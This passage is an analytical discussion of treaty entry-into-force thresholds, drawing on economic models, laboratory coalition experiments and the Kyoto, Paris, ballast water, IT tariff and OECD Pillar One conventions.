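| Required cut per member | Thresholds that work | Best threshold for members | Total cut at that threshold | Payoff per member |
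|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 to 10 | 10 | 100 | 4,250 |
| 12.5 | 4 to 10 | 8 | 100 | 3,828 |
| 15 | 5 to 8 | 7 | 105 | 3,300 |

Members prefer a threshold equal to *a* divided by the cut required of each member, or the nearest workable whole number. If the treaty requires a larger cut from each member, they therefore prefer a lower threshold. The total cut stays at about 100, so stricter requirements mainly change who makes the cuts.

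The threshold that is best for the members may not be best for the environment. When each member must cut 12.5 units, raising the threshold from eight to ten increases the total cut from 100 to 125 but lowers each member's payoff to 3,516. When each must cut 15 units, a threshold of eight gives the largest total cut, 120, but leaves the members barely better off than without a treaty.

Lighter duties can be a good bargain. In this example, the best treaty for the group includes all ten countries and requires each to cut only about 8.7 units, for a payoff of 4,348. Because costs rise steeply as cuts deepen, ten countries making moderate cuts can achieve the same total at lower cost than seven making deep ones. The objection does apply to much weaker duties. If the treaty required cuts of only 5 units, a threshold of ten would still work, but each country would gain only about 480 over no treaty,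 compared with about 1,270 under the best treaty.

A high threshold can also make strong duties easier to accept. In Köke and Lange's model, a country ratifies if its benefit from each unit of cuts is at least

extra cost of the required cut ÷ (threshold × extra units cut)

where "extra" means beyond what the country would do alone. Take a country that would cut 4 units by itself and whose costs are half the square of its cut. If a treaty requires 36 units, it will ratify only if each unit is worth at least 4 to it when the threshold is five, but 2 is enough when the threshold is ten. The country bears the same cost in both cases, but twice as many others match its effort.

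Negotiators in this model still weaken the treaty's duties, asking for smaller cuts than they would like, to improve the chance of ratification. As they become less certain about how voters will act, they at first weaken the treaty further. But if voters are very unpredictable, concessions hardly affect the outcome, so the negotiators return to the cuts they originally wanted.

The available evidence on treaties does not show a strong trade-off between demanding terms and participation. In *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms*, Bernauer and colleagues examined more than 200 global environmental treaties since 1950. Treaties with more specific obligations had slightly fewer ratifications, but the difference was not statistically significant. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect on ratification either.

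This is weaker evidence against the trade-off than it seems. Specific duties need not be demanding, since a treaty can set out in detail what states must report each year and require nothing else. Negotiators also write the duties with ratification in mind. If they weaken a treaty whenever they expect states to resist it, the demanding treaties will be the ones that states were already willing to join, and weak and strong treaties may end up with similar numbers of members. The study counts ratifications, not the thresholds negotiators set, so it cannot show whether they accepted weaker obligations in exchange for a higher threshold.

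## Laboratory tests of participation thresholds

Each treaty has only one threshold, so its record can't show what a different threshold would have done. In a laboratory, researchers set the payoffs and can change the threshold rule while keeping the payoffs fixed.

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, designed an experiment that resembles a treaty negotiation. Their 72 players stayed in the same groups of six for 20 rounds. In each round, a group first voted on how many members a coalition would need, and the number with the most votes became the threshold. Each player then decided whether to join. If enough joined, every member paid 10, and each payment gave everyone in the group 4.5, whether or not they had joined. If too few joined, nobody paid and each player kept 10.

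In the first stage, players saw one another's intended votes before voting closed. In the second, they saw how many players had joined, refused or not yet decided, so a pivotal player knew that the coalition depended on her.

### When everyone is needed

In half of the groups, all six payments were worth having, so the best outcome was a coalition of six, in which each player earned 27. These groups set the threshold at six in 86 of 120 rounds, and the coalition formed in 82 of those. A coalition of some size formed in 85 per cent of all rounds, and players earned 87.5 per cent of the maximum. A group that never cooperated would have earned 37 per cent, so these groups achieved about four-fifths of the possible gain from cooperation.

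It is less certain how much the threshold contributed to this result, because McEvoy and colleagues did not run the same game without one. They compare their result with three earlier coalition experiments without a threshold, where efficiency was 60.5, 57.9 and 22 per cent. But 22 per cent is less than their own players would have earned by doing nothing, so the two experiments must differ in their payoffs or in how they measure efficiency.

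The 60.5 per cent figure comes from *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009). Players first decided whether to join an institution that would punish free riders, and those who joined then voted on what it should do. Institutions formed, and they raised cooperation and group welfare.

The 22 per cent comes from Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*. Few players joined a coalition that required its members to do what was best for the coalition as a whole. Coalitions that required less did not attract more members, which suggests that negotiators may not gain members by weakening a treaty's duties. Players did better when each member could propose a minimum contribution and all members had to contribute at least the lowest amount proposed.

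### When three of six would do

In the other groups, only the first three payments had any value. An efficient coalition had three members, who got 13.5 each, and three outsiders, who got 23.5. Since 13.5 is more than 10, self-interested players should have voted for a threshold of three and then met it. They often did neither:

| | All six needed | Three enough |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the efficient threshold | 61% | 43% |
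| Rounds in which groups adopted it | 86 of 120 | 59 of 120 |
| Rounds in which the efficient coalition formed | 82 | 28 |
| Rounds in which any coalition formed | 85% | 47.5% |
| Share of maximum payoff | 87.5% | 68.7% |

When the threshold was three, these groups would have earned 54 per cent of the maximum by doing nothing, so they captured less than a third of the possible gain.

Players cast more than a quarter of their votes for a threshold of six. A member gets 13.5 in a coalition of six, the same as in a coalition of three, so requiring everyone to join only takes 10 away from each of the three players who would have stayed out. Groups still adopted this threshold in 31 rounds and met it in 22 of them.

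Even when groups chose a threshold of three, they failed to reach it in 31 of 59 rounds. In 18 of those failures, the pivotal player who refused to join had voted for three, and in another 11 she had voted for a higher number. Refusing left her with 10 instead of the 13.5 she would have had if the coalition had formed.

McEvoy and colleagues explain this by inequality aversion, using a model from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In the model, a player's payoff is reduced by α times the average amount by which the other players out-earn her, where α measures how much she dislikes earning less than others. In a coalition of three, three of the five other players earn 10 more than a member, which averages to 6 across the five. A pivotal player earns 3.5 more by joining, so she refuses if 6α is greater than 3.5, that is, if α is above about 0.58. She may still vote for a threshold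 of three, because she would like three other players to form the coalition.

In the ten-state game, this kind of aversion would be most likely to block small agreements. With a threshold of four, a member gains only 2 while six outsiders each get 10 more than it does, so an α of 0.3 is enough to make a pivotal state refuse to join. With a threshold of seven, a member gains 11 and there are only three outsiders, so α would have to exceed 3.3 before a pivotal state refused.

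A less psychological explanation is also possible. The same six people played 20 rounds together, and a player may have refused so as not to become one of the three who always paid.

### The gap between members and outsiders

Players could not build that kind of reputation in the experiments of McEvoy and Stranlund (2016), in *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, who reshuffled their groups of ten after each of 13 rounds. A coalition acted only if it was large enough for its members to gain, which required either three or six members depending on the payoffs. An outsider earned either 7 or 15 more than a member. The table gives the share of 52 trials in which a coalition formed:

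| Members needed | Gap of 7 | Gap of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 96% | 75% |
| 6 of 10 | 87% | 62% |

Self-interested players would have succeeded every time, because a pivotal player would earn 10 by joining when the gap was small and 11 when it was large, but only 8 if the coalition failed. Yet coalitions failed more often when the gap was large, even though joining paid slightly more. This is hard to explain unless players cared somewhat about what others earned.

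The trials took place at two universities, but any difference between their students could not explain both falls, because the trials with the larger gap took place at one university when the threshold was three and at the other when it was six.

Coalitions formed somewhat less often under the higher threshold, though the evidence for this difference is statistically weak. McEvoy and Stranlund had expected the higher threshold to help, since it leaves fewer free riders. They suggest that larger coalitions are harder to coordinate.

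They also cite two experiments from the 1980s in which groups of seven succeeded less often when they needed five contributors rather than three. Promising to return contributions if the attempt failed did not significantly change how many people contributed. That result is some evidence against the view that a clause encourages ratification by protecting states from wasted effort.

McEvoy and Stranlund took some of their data from McEvoy's *Not It*, which examines when players opt out. When free riding paid more, players were more likely to rush to opt out and leave the others to become pivotal.

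### Does a lower threshold succeed more often?

The case for a low threshold is that a treaty can still take effect if a few countries refuse to join. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, tested this with 196 students in fixed groups of four over ten rounds. Each player had 20 points, and every point contributed gave each of the four players 0.4 points. Before contributing, players could join an institution that would make its members contribute all their points. If all four joined, each got 32 points. If three joined and the outsider contributed nothing, each member got 24 and the outsider got 44.

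Some groups needed all four players to join and others needed three. A third set of groups first tried for four and, if that failed, could try again with a threshold of three.

| | Four needed | Three needed | Four, then three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution formed | 57% | 44% | 53% |
| – with all four players | 57% | 9% | 35% |
| – with three players | – | 35% | 18% |
| Average contribution (out of 20) | 13.6 | 9.3 | 12.4 |
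| Average payoff | 28.2 | 25.6 | 27.4 |

Lowering the threshold made no statistically significant difference to how many institutions formed (top row), but those that did form were smaller. Contributions therefore fell significantly when groups needed only three members from the start. Players who stayed out under the three-member rule earned 27.1 on average, no more than the average player under the four-member rule, because the institution they hoped to exploit often failed to form.

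The lower threshold failed to help because players became less willing to join. If each player had joined independently, the formation rates would imply that a player joined about 87 per cent of the time when all four were needed, but only 58 per cent when three were enough. For the three-member rule, the mixed-strategy calculation from the ten-state game, applied to these payoffs, predicts that each player joins 50 per cent of the time and an institution forms 31 per cent of the time. The students formed institutions more often than predicted, but far less often than players who could agree on which three should join.

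The four-member rule also fell well short of the certain success that weak dominance predicts. It succeeded 57 per cent of the time, compared with 82 of 86 rounds in McEvoy and colleagues' experiment, but Gerber and colleagues' players had to choose without seeing what the others chose. Ratifications are public, so a treaty is closer to McEvoy and colleagues' experiment in this respect. But their 86 rounds include only groups that had just voted to require everyone to join, and those groups were probably the readiest to cooperate.

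Full institutions formed less often when players knew that they could fall back on three members (35 per cent of rounds) than when they could not (57 per cent), though this difference is only weakly significant. After a first attempt failed, three-member institutions also formed less often than when three was the rule from the start. Gerber and colleagues suggest that players took the failure as a sign that someone meant to free ride. Even so, average contributions with the fallback were not significantly lower than under the strict rule.

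Inequality aversion looks less common in these results than in those of McEvoy and colleagues. Most groups that needed three members repeatedly formed three-member institutions and so tolerated a free rider. Gerber and colleagues judge that at least 56 per cent of the players in those groups behaved as if they cared only about their own payoffs, and that 19 per cent strongly disliked earning less than others. They infer these types from the same choices they are trying to explain, so the shares are rough. Kosfeld and colleagues, by contrast, found that most players would not set up an institution that left anyone out.

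### Larger groups

Even a small minority who refuse unequal coalitions can do a lot of harm if each of them has a veto. In the newest of these experiments, Detemple and Kosfeld's *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation* (2025), 308 students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four, eight or twelve. Players first said whether they were willing to commit to contributing. Those who were willing then learned how many of them there were and voted on whether to go ahead, which required a unanimous vote.

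With four players, the results were much like those of Kosfeld and colleagues, and an institution formed in 39 per cent of rounds. The rate fell to 15 per cent with eight players and 11 per cent with twelve. Average contributions fell from 6.0 points out of 10 to 3.2 and then 2.4. A coalition of a given share of the group, such as half, was equally profitable at every group size, so self-interested players should have done equally well in all three.

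About a fifth of the players always voted against coalitions that included at least three-quarters of the group but not all of it, though they almost always voted yes when everyone was willing to join. Their share did not differ significantly with group size, but a larger coalition is more likely to include one of them. If one player in five always refuses, the chance that a coalition has no such player is 51 per cent for a coalition of three, 21 per cent for seven and 9 per cent for eleven. Coalitions of these sizes, each one player short of the full group, went ahead 44, 12 and 28 per cent of the time, respectively.

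The figure for coalitions of eleven is higher than this simple calculation suggests because only about one vote in ten went against them. But inequality aversion does not easily explain even those votes. A member of a coalition of eleven gets 21, while players in groups of twelve averaged about 12 when coalitions failed, and only one person does better than the members. A player would refuse these terms only if α were about 9, roughly fifteen times the value that explains refusals in McEvoy and colleagues' game. More likely, some players were bargaining, and voted no to press the last person into joining in a later round. This sometimes worked in groups of four, where a player who had stayed out joined in the next round 45 per cent of the time after such a rejection, compared with 28 per cent in larger groups.

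This experiment doesn't directly test a clause that fixes the threshold in advance. Under a clause requiring nine of twelve players, a player who objects to free riders can stay out, but this stops the coalition only if it leaves fewer than nine members. In this experiment, any willing player could veto a coalition of eleven. Players who knew that all twelve had to join would also have had less reason to hold out than these players did. The result is most relevant to treaties whose clause gives particular states a veto, and to groups that must decide whether to go ahead after someone has refused.

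### From students to governments

The experiments favoured high thresholds because every player stood to gain from any coalition that met the threshold. No player represented a state that would lose from even the largest treaty, and such states are the main reason not to require everyone to join. McEvoy and colleagues did run versions in which half the players got 5 from each payment and half got 4, and found no significant effect on how often coalitions formed. But states can differ by far more than that, and they often don't know what a treaty will be worth to them, let alone to others.

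The software also made members contribute once a coalition formed, so the experiments tested only whether people would join. A government has to consider whether other members will keep their promises, and it may value a seventh ratification less if it doubts that the seventh state will comply.

Using students in place of governments could bias the results in either direction. The players in Gerber and colleagues' experiment earned about 13 euros each and decided alone, without parliaments or voters to persuade. A legislature might well object to a treaty that exempts a rival, but for different reasons from a student who dislikes earning less than another player. For example, it may fear that industry will move to the exempt country, and this material loss could make refusal more likely than in the laboratory. Governments can also rewrite the obligations or pay a reluctant state to join,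 which the students could not do.

Gerber and colleagues say they are hesitant to draw bold policy conclusions from a small experiment, but they still think it supports strict participation rules, including for a successor to the Kyoto Protocol. That is too much to conclude from groups of four in which everyone gained, especially given how badly larger groups did in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment. McEvoy and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that some treaties may set their thresholds inefficiently high to limit what free riders can gain. Their players did this, but it is hard to tell whether treaty negotiators do, since they may also demand full participation simply because every member's contribution is worth having.

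## Counting states, counting shares and naming states

In the ten-state game, any seven states can ratify with the same effect, but real states differ in how much their participation matters. A treaty that only counts ratifications gives Iceland the same weight as the United States, and it could enter into force without any of the states whose restraint matters most. Negotiators can avoid this by counting something else, such as emissions or ships, or by listing the states whose ratification they need. Their choice determines which states can keep the treaty from entering into force, and so which states the clause gives a reason to join.

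### Who can block

Suppose a treaty enters into force once its ratifiers account for at least T per cent of some quantity. If a state with a share of w per cent refuses and everyone else ratifies, the ratifiers have 100 − w per cent between them. The treaty fails if that is less than T, so a state can block it alone if

w > 100 − T.

With a threshold of 55 per cent, for example, a state needs a share of more than 45 per cent to have a veto. Each refusal by another state lowers this bar. If states with a combined share of R have already refused, a further state can block the treaty if

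w > 100 − T − R.

The right-hand side is the treaty's slack, meaning the share that can still stay out without stopping it.

Take the earlier example of four states that produce 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent of emissions, and call them A, B, C and D. The table shows which states could block alone under three different clauses:

| Who has refused | Any three of the four | 60 per cent of emissions | State A by name |
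|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | none | none | A |
| D (15%) | A, B, C | A | A |
| C (20%) | A, B, D | A, B | A |
| B (25%) | A, C, D | A, C | A |
| A (40%) | B, C, D | B, C, D | treaty has failed |

When the clause counts states, one refusal makes all the others pivotal at the same time. When it counts shares of emissions, the largest states become pivotal first, and a small state may never become pivotal. A clause that names states, like the one in the nuclear test ban treaty, gives each named state a veto and lets unnamed states stay out without blocking entry into force.

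A small change in the threshold can give a state a veto. State A has no veto at 60 per cent, because the other three states have exactly 60 per cent between them, but it has one at 61 per cent.

A state can also bring a treaty into force without being able to block it. Under the 60 per cent rule, if A has already ratified, C can bring the treaty into force by ratifying, but B could do so if C refused. Only a state that can block the treaty is pivotal, because a state that can bring it into force but not block it can wait for another state to ratify instead.

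### Kyoto's two conditions

Article 25 of the Kyoto Protocol required ratification by at least 55 parties to the UN climate convention. These had to include industrialised countries ("Annex I" parties) that together had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

The required number of states was easier to reach than the required share of emissions. Iceland was the 55th state to ratify, according to Cliffipedia's *List of parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, although it produced less than 0.02 per cent of the group's emissions. By the time Russia ratified in November 2004, the Protocol had 128 parties. Only 30 industrialised countries would have binding targets, according to a climate secretariat release carried in Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 05* (2004). Developing countries could join without accepting a target, so they had no emissions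 limits to avoid by staying out.

The emissions share was much harder to reach. In the official table, which the UNFCCC (the UN climate convention) published with the report of the Kyoto conference, the United States had 36.1 per cent of the group's emissions, Russia 17.4, Japan 8.5, Germany 7.4, the United Kingdom 4.3, Canada 3.3 and Australia 2.1. No country had more than 45 per cent, so none had a veto at the start. The United States and Russia were the only pair that could have blocked the Protocol, since even the United States and Japan together had only 44.7 per cent.

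The United States could therefore leave without stopping the Protocol, and in 2001 President George W. Bush withdrew its support. Australia also refused to ratify. The official figures show how these refusals changed the other countries' positions:

| Who has refused | Slack (percentage points) | Countries that could then block alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45.0 | none |
| United States | 8.9 | Russia |
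| United States and Australia | 6.8 | Russia, Japan, Germany |

After the American withdrawal, Japan's share was almost large enough to block the Protocol alone, and adding Austria's would have been enough. Germany's position matters less than the table suggests, because the European Union's members tended to act together on climate. The fifteen states that belonged to the EU when the Protocol was negotiated had 24.2 per cent between them, so as a bloc they could have stopped it once the United States withdrew.

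By November 2004 every industrialised country in the table had ratified except Russia, the United States, Australia, Liechtenstein and Monaco. Those that had ratified accounted for 44.4 per cent of the emissions. Australia's share was too small to reach the threshold, so without the United States, only Russia's ratification could. Russia deposited its ratification on 18 November 2004, and the Protocol entered into force 90 days later, on 16 February 2005.

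Given who else stayed out, Russia's decision would have determined whether the Protocol entered into force under any threshold from 47 to 61 per cent, not only the actual 55. A threshold of 44 per cent would have let the Protocol start without Russia. One of 64 per cent would have given the United States a veto from the beginning, and its rejection of the Protocol in 2001 would have blocked entry into force unless it later reversed that decision.

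### Why Russia ratified

Under the pivotal mechanism, a state in Russia's position should ratify if it gains more from the treaty than it gives up. In its statement on ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, which WIPO reproduces in its treaty database, Russia said it had considered the fact that the Protocol could take effect "only if the Russian Federation ratifies it". It also warned that its commitments would have serious consequences for its social and economic development. Taken at face value, the statement shows a government accepting a burden because the treaty could not take effect without it.

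There are good reasons not to take the statement entirely at face value. It lists Russia's decisive position as one factor among several, including the Protocol's importance for international cooperation, and any government would like to be seen as having rescued an agreement. It is also doubtful that the Protocol placed much of a burden on Russia. Russia's target was to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and they had fallen far below that when its economy collapsed in the 1990s. Because the Protocol allowed countries to trade emissions credits, Russia could expect to have some to sell. A state in that position has little temptation to free ride, so Russia's ratification is weak evidence that the clause overcame such a temptation.

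Being pivotal also gives a state bargaining power. Suppose the ten-state treaty has a threshold of seven, three states have refused for good, and six have ratified. The seventh state gains 11 by ratifying, so it should ratify without being offered anything more. But the other six stand to gain 66 between them, and the seventh may pretend to be reluctant to get part of that. It could ask for money, a more generous way of counting its own emissions, or support on an unrelated matter such as trade.

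All seven states are equally necessary in this example, but each gives up its bargaining power when it ratifies, so the last one to decide is in the strongest position. With the United States and Australia out, the Protocol could not enter into force without both Japan and Russia, and Japan gave up its bargaining power by ratifying first.

A pivotal state may win a concession for reasons other than being pivotal. Large countries win favours in negotiations for many reasons, and Russia, as one of the largest emitters, might have won some even without a veto. The most useful comparison would be between what other governments offered Russia before and after about March 2001, when the American withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol made Russia's ratification indispensable. Even if the offers improved after that, other governments might have been more generous because they were anxious to keep the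 remaining large emitters.

The other countries' decisions are more informative about the mechanism than Russia's. The mechanism fits the two important absentees quite well. The United States could not block the Protocol when it withdrew, and Australia could not have blocked it at any point. Australia stayed out even though its target allowed its emissions to rise to 8 per cent above their 1990 level. It ratified in December 2007, according to the encyclopedia entry *Kyoto Protocol*, almost three years after the treaty entered into force.

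But the mechanism is a poor explanation of why most members joined. Apart from Russia, Japan and the fifteen EU states, thirteen countries in the official table had ratified by November 2004. The largest, Canada, had a share of only 3.3 per cent, so none could have blocked the Protocol alone. By the logic of the ten-state game, all thirteen should have stayed out. Some, such as Poland and Romania, were former communist countries whose emissions had fallen like Russia's, so joining probably cost them little. That doesn't explain why Canada, Norway or New Zealand joined. For most of the industrialised members, something other than a decisive vote must have made ratification worthwhile.

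### Counting the whole world's emissions

Kyoto's share condition left out most of the world. In February 2005 the United States produced about 24 per cent of global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels, and China, the second-largest emitter, about half as much, according to figures quoted in UN News' *UN's Kyoto treaty against global warming comes into force*. China had no target, and its emissions did not count towards the share condition. Leaving developing countries out of the total made the American share much larger and an American refusal more damaging.

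The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept the two thresholds of 55 but changed what they measured, requiring 55 parties that accounted for at least an estimated 55 per cent of total global greenhouse gas emissions. The UNFCCC's table for this purpose listed China at 20.1 per cent, the United States at 17.9, the European Union at 12.1, Russia at 7.5 and India at 4.1.

These shares made the Paris Agreement much harder to block than Kyoto, where one large refusal was enough to make Russia indispensable. If the United States alone had refused to join Paris, the remaining states' shares would still have exceeded the threshold by 27.1 points, which was more than any other state's share. If China had refused as well, that margin would have fallen to 7.0 points, and Russia could have blocked the agreement alone. The EU could also have blocked it if its members had acted together.

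Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, and it met both conditions on 5 October 2016, according to the depositary's announcement in the United Nations' *Entry into Force* (2016). Deposits by several EU countries took it past the threshold, and by the next day 74 parties with more than 58 per cent of emissions had ratified, according to UNESCO (2016). The agreement entered into force 30 days after meeting the conditions, less than eleven months after its adoption, whereas Kyoto had taken more than seven years.

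The EU countries' ratifications met the threshold for entry into force, but those countries were not pivotal as Russia had been. States with about 42 per cent of emissions had still not ratified, and any group of them with a large enough share could have met the threshold instead. Since no single state could hold up the agreement, none had a strong claim to be paid for joining.

The different way of counting does not fully explain why the Paris Agreement entered into force so quickly. The agreement lets each government choose its own emissions target, so ratifying it commits a state to much less than Kyoto's fixed targets did. It might have entered into force just as quickly with Kyoto's denominator, or without any share threshold. The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* status page lists 194 parties, out of 198 parties to the climate convention, which also suggests that most states didn't need a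 threshold to persuade them to join.

### A third of the world's ships

Shipping treaties often count tonnage. The Ballast Water Management Convention aims to stop ships from carrying invasive species in their ballast tanks. It needed ratification by 30 states whose merchant fleets together made up at least 35 per cent of the world's gross tonnage, and it would enter into force twelve months after it met both conditions.

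A threshold of 35 per cent gives a state a veto only if it has more than 65 per cent of the world's fleet, and no state comes close. The clause therefore does almost nothing to discourage free riding. It is meant to ensure that the rules cover a reasonable part of the industry before they bind anyone. The treaty was still slow to start, and the trade site Maritime Cyprus counted twelve years of uncertainty about when the rules would take effect.

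The last of those years went on a dispute over arithmetic. In October 2015 the treaty had 44 parties with 32.89 per cent of the tonnage, according to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that administers it. Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana ratified in November, and nobody could say whether that was enough. Over the following months, officials and industry groups produced several figures for the same 47 states:

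| Source of the figure | Share of world tonnage |
|---|---|
| Data for 2014 | 34.07% |
| Partly unverified 2015 data | apparently just over 35% |
| IMO's upper limit, January 2016 | 34.56% |
| Verified data for 31 December 2015 | 34.35% |

The figure of 34.07 per cent comes from the ship classification society ABS (2015). The second figure came from data that the IMO collects mainly to work out how much each member should contribute to its budget. Governments confirm their fleet figures by the end of October each year, and the IMO sometimes has to use them before anyone has checked them. When these data suggested that the treaty had crossed the threshold, Seatrade Maritime (2015) reported that industry sources put the difference in question as low as 0.02 to 0.03 per cent.

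IMO's *Entry into force still unconfirmed* (2015) explained that some parties had gained tonnage between June and November while others had lost it. The Secretary-General therefore ordered a full check of the figures as they stood when the three countries ratified. IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* gave the agency's upper limit, and ECO Magazine's *IMO: Verification of Tonnage Figures for BWM Convention Completed* reported the final result. Maritime Cyprus later attributed the false alarm to Indonesia, whose fleet was smaller than the records had shown.

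This mattered to shipowners because the treaty's timetable depended on when it met the threshold. If the November ratifications had been enough, the rules would have applied from 24 November 2016. ABS pointed out that, even if the check confirmed that the threshold had been met, it was unclear whether the date would be that of Indonesia's ratification. Owners would have had to buy and install treatment equipment without knowing whether the twelve-month countdown had started.

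Finland's very small fleet was enough to take the total past the threshold. It had 0.14 per cent of world tonnage and, on the figures available beforehand, would bring the total to 35.01 per cent, according to Chambers, in *Finnish ballast water convention approval to trigger global ratification*. When Finland joined on 8 September 2016, the official total was 35.1441 per cent (IMO (2016)), which differed from the forecast by almost as much as Finland's whole share.

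Finland's ratification met the threshold for the treaty to enter into force. Unlike Russia's, it wasn't essential, because states with nearly two-thirds of the world's tonnage were still outside the treaty and almost any other shipping nation could have met the threshold instead.

Doubts about the count would be more harmful in a treaty that relied on pivotal states. In the ten-state game with a threshold of seven, suppose a state knows that either six or seven others have ratified but not which. It gains 11 by ratifying if the number is six and loses 7 if the number is seven, so it should ratify only if it thinks the chance of six is at least 39 per cent. A state that suspects the threshold has already been met has a reason to wait for the official figures.

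A ship's tonnage counts toward the fleet of the state whose flag it flies, wherever its owner lives. This is how landlocked Switzerland and Mongolia came to be among the 47 states with merchant fleets to count. A threshold based on compute share would need a similar rule for chips that a company from one country keeps in another.

### Ninety per cent of a market

Trade negotiators have required a much higher share. In December 1996 a group of members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to abolish tariffs on computers and other information technology products. The Information Technology Agreement would take effect only if its participants accounted for about 90 per cent of world trade in those products.

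The high threshold limited free riding. WTO members must normally offer the same tariff to all other members, so a country that kept its own tariffs would still benefit when others removed theirs. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the countries that kept their tariffs could together account for at most a tenth of the trade. Any economy with more than a tenth could therefore stop the agreement from taking effect by staying out.

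In March 1997 the agreement still depended on a "critical mass" of countries joining, though the signs were good, according to records of the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas (1997). By 2 April the participants had approved 25 schedules of tariff cuts, covering more than 92 per cent of the trade, according to the WTO documents reprinted in *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration* (1997). A participant with 3 per cent of the trade could probably have stopped the agreement then by withholding its schedule, but none did, and the first tariff cuts followed on 1 July. That December, an Irish government statement put the coverage at 93 per cent (Oireachtas, 1997).

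This is an encouraging example of a demanding threshold, but the case was an easy one. According to the Irish statement, the industry drove the agreement, which was expected to lower consumer prices. A country that cuts its own tariffs gets part of the benefit at home, even if no other country follows. In terms of the ten-state game, b may have been close to c or even above it for many participants, so they had less to gain by staying out than a state that has to cut pollution for the benefit of others.

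### A veto without a name

A share threshold can give one state a veto without naming it. The clearest case is the *Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One*, a tax treaty drafted at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It would let countries tax part of the profits that the largest multinational companies make from customers in their territory, even if the companies are based elsewhere. In return, members would give up their digital services taxes.

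The convention requires ratification by 30 states with at least 600 points between them. An annex divides about a thousand points among countries according to how many of the companies have their headquarters in each. The United States has 486 points, China 94, Hong Kong 88, France 56 and the United Kingdom 49. All countries except the United States have 513 points combined, 87 short of the threshold, so the convention cannot enter into force without US ratification.

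No other country has this power. If the United States ratified, the rest would need only 114 more points, which they could reach without China and Hong Kong.

Once these conditions were met, the states that had ratified would still have to meet and decide whether and when to bring the convention into force. The decision would need a simple majority of those states and, again, 600 points, so the United States would have a second veto after ratifying. The convention would end if a withdrawal took the members' total below 550 points. Under the original figures, an American withdrawal would do this even if every other country had joined.

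There was a sensible reason for this measure. Countries where the companies are based would have to give tax relief to prevent the same profits from being taxed twice, so a convention without most of those countries would not work as intended. But the measure gave a veto to the state with the most tax revenue to lose. In the ten-state game, a veto persuades a state to join only if the treaty leaves it better off than no treaty, and otherwise ensures that the treaty fails.

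On 13 January 2025, the negotiators' co-chairs reported that countries had still not reached consensus on the convention (EY, 2025). A week later, a US presidential memorandum ended the country's participation (Digital Policy Alert, *US participation in OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A*). Under the points system, the convention could not then take effect unless the United States returned. The Kyoto Protocol, where the US share was smaller and the threshold slightly lower, took effect without the United States.

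### Frozen and moving baselines

Every share threshold needs a set of figures. Treaties differ in who provides them, and in whether they are fixed in advance or can change while states are deciding whether to ratify:

| Treaty | Who measures | Date of the figures | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | Governments report, climate secretariat compiles | Reports received by 11 December 1997, for 1990 emissions | Frozen |
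| Paris Agreement | Governments report, climate secretariat compiles | Latest reports at 12 December 2015, for years from 1990 to 2013 | Frozen |
| Ballast Water Convention | A private data company, partly from governments' figures | Normally 31 December each year | Moving |
| Information Technology Agreement | WTO documents gave the share | April 1997 | Counted within four months of the declaration |
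| Pillar One convention | Negotiators, then the members | Points written into the treaty | Frozen until entry into force, then updated |

A frozen baseline lets every government work out, from the day a treaty opens for signature, which refusals would keep it from entering into force. It also stops governments from changing the result by revising their figures, but it locks in any errors and gaps in those figures.

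Kyoto's table covers only the 34 industrialised countries that had filed their reports by the day the Protocol was adopted. Croatia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Ukraine had emissions targets but are missing from it, so their ratifications added nothing to the share. The table also leaves out emissions from land use, because countries had reported them in different ways.

The Paris figures are even rougher. China's are for 2005, India's for 2000 and the United States' for 2013. Five countries have no figure at all. The table lists higher emissions for Sierra Leone than for Saudi Arabia, which is hard to believe. According to a note to the table, it is not an accurate estimate of global emissions and should be used only for the threshold.

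These flaws matter only if they change who can block entry into force. The most obvious worry about Kyoto's figures, the age of the Russian data, made little difference. Russia's 17.4 per cent share dated from before its emissions collapsed, but newer figures would not have let the other ratifiers reach the 55 per cent threshold without help. Even if Russia's emissions had been removed from the total altogether, they would have had only 53.7 per cent of the remainder, because the American refusal to ratify had left so little room for other states to stay out.

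The age of the Chinese figures could have mattered more for Paris. China and the United States together had 38.0 per cent of emissions, too little to block the agreement. If China's emissions had been about 64 per cent higher than its 2005 figure and everyone else's had stayed the same, the two countries' share would have passed 45 per cent, enough to block it. Fast growth in one country can therefore create a joint veto that a frozen table does not show. This risk would be greater for a quantity that grows as quickly as AI computing capacity.

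A moving baseline avoids this by following the real distribution, but then states outside the treaty can push the threshold further away by growing. Shipowners can also move their vessels to another flag for reasons unrelated to the treaty. As with ballast water, whether the threshold is met can depend on hundredths of a percentage point in data that nobody has checked.

Rounding can cause trouble even in a frozen table. After Russia joined Kyoto, the ratifiers' share of emissions is usually given as 61.6 per cent, the sum of the rounded national percentages. The unrounded emissions give 61.8 per cent. The difference didn't matter because the threshold was 55 per cent, but 0.2 points is more than the share of world tonnage held by the state that brought the Ballast Water Convention into force by joining.

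The Pillar One convention combines the two approaches. Its points stay fixed while states decide whether to ratify, so states can see from the start who has a veto. After entry into force, the members update the points as companies grow, shrink or move. This keeps the rule for ending the convention from depending permanently on where companies had their headquarters when negotiators wrote the annex.

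## The Montreal Protocol's threshold and its trade restrictions

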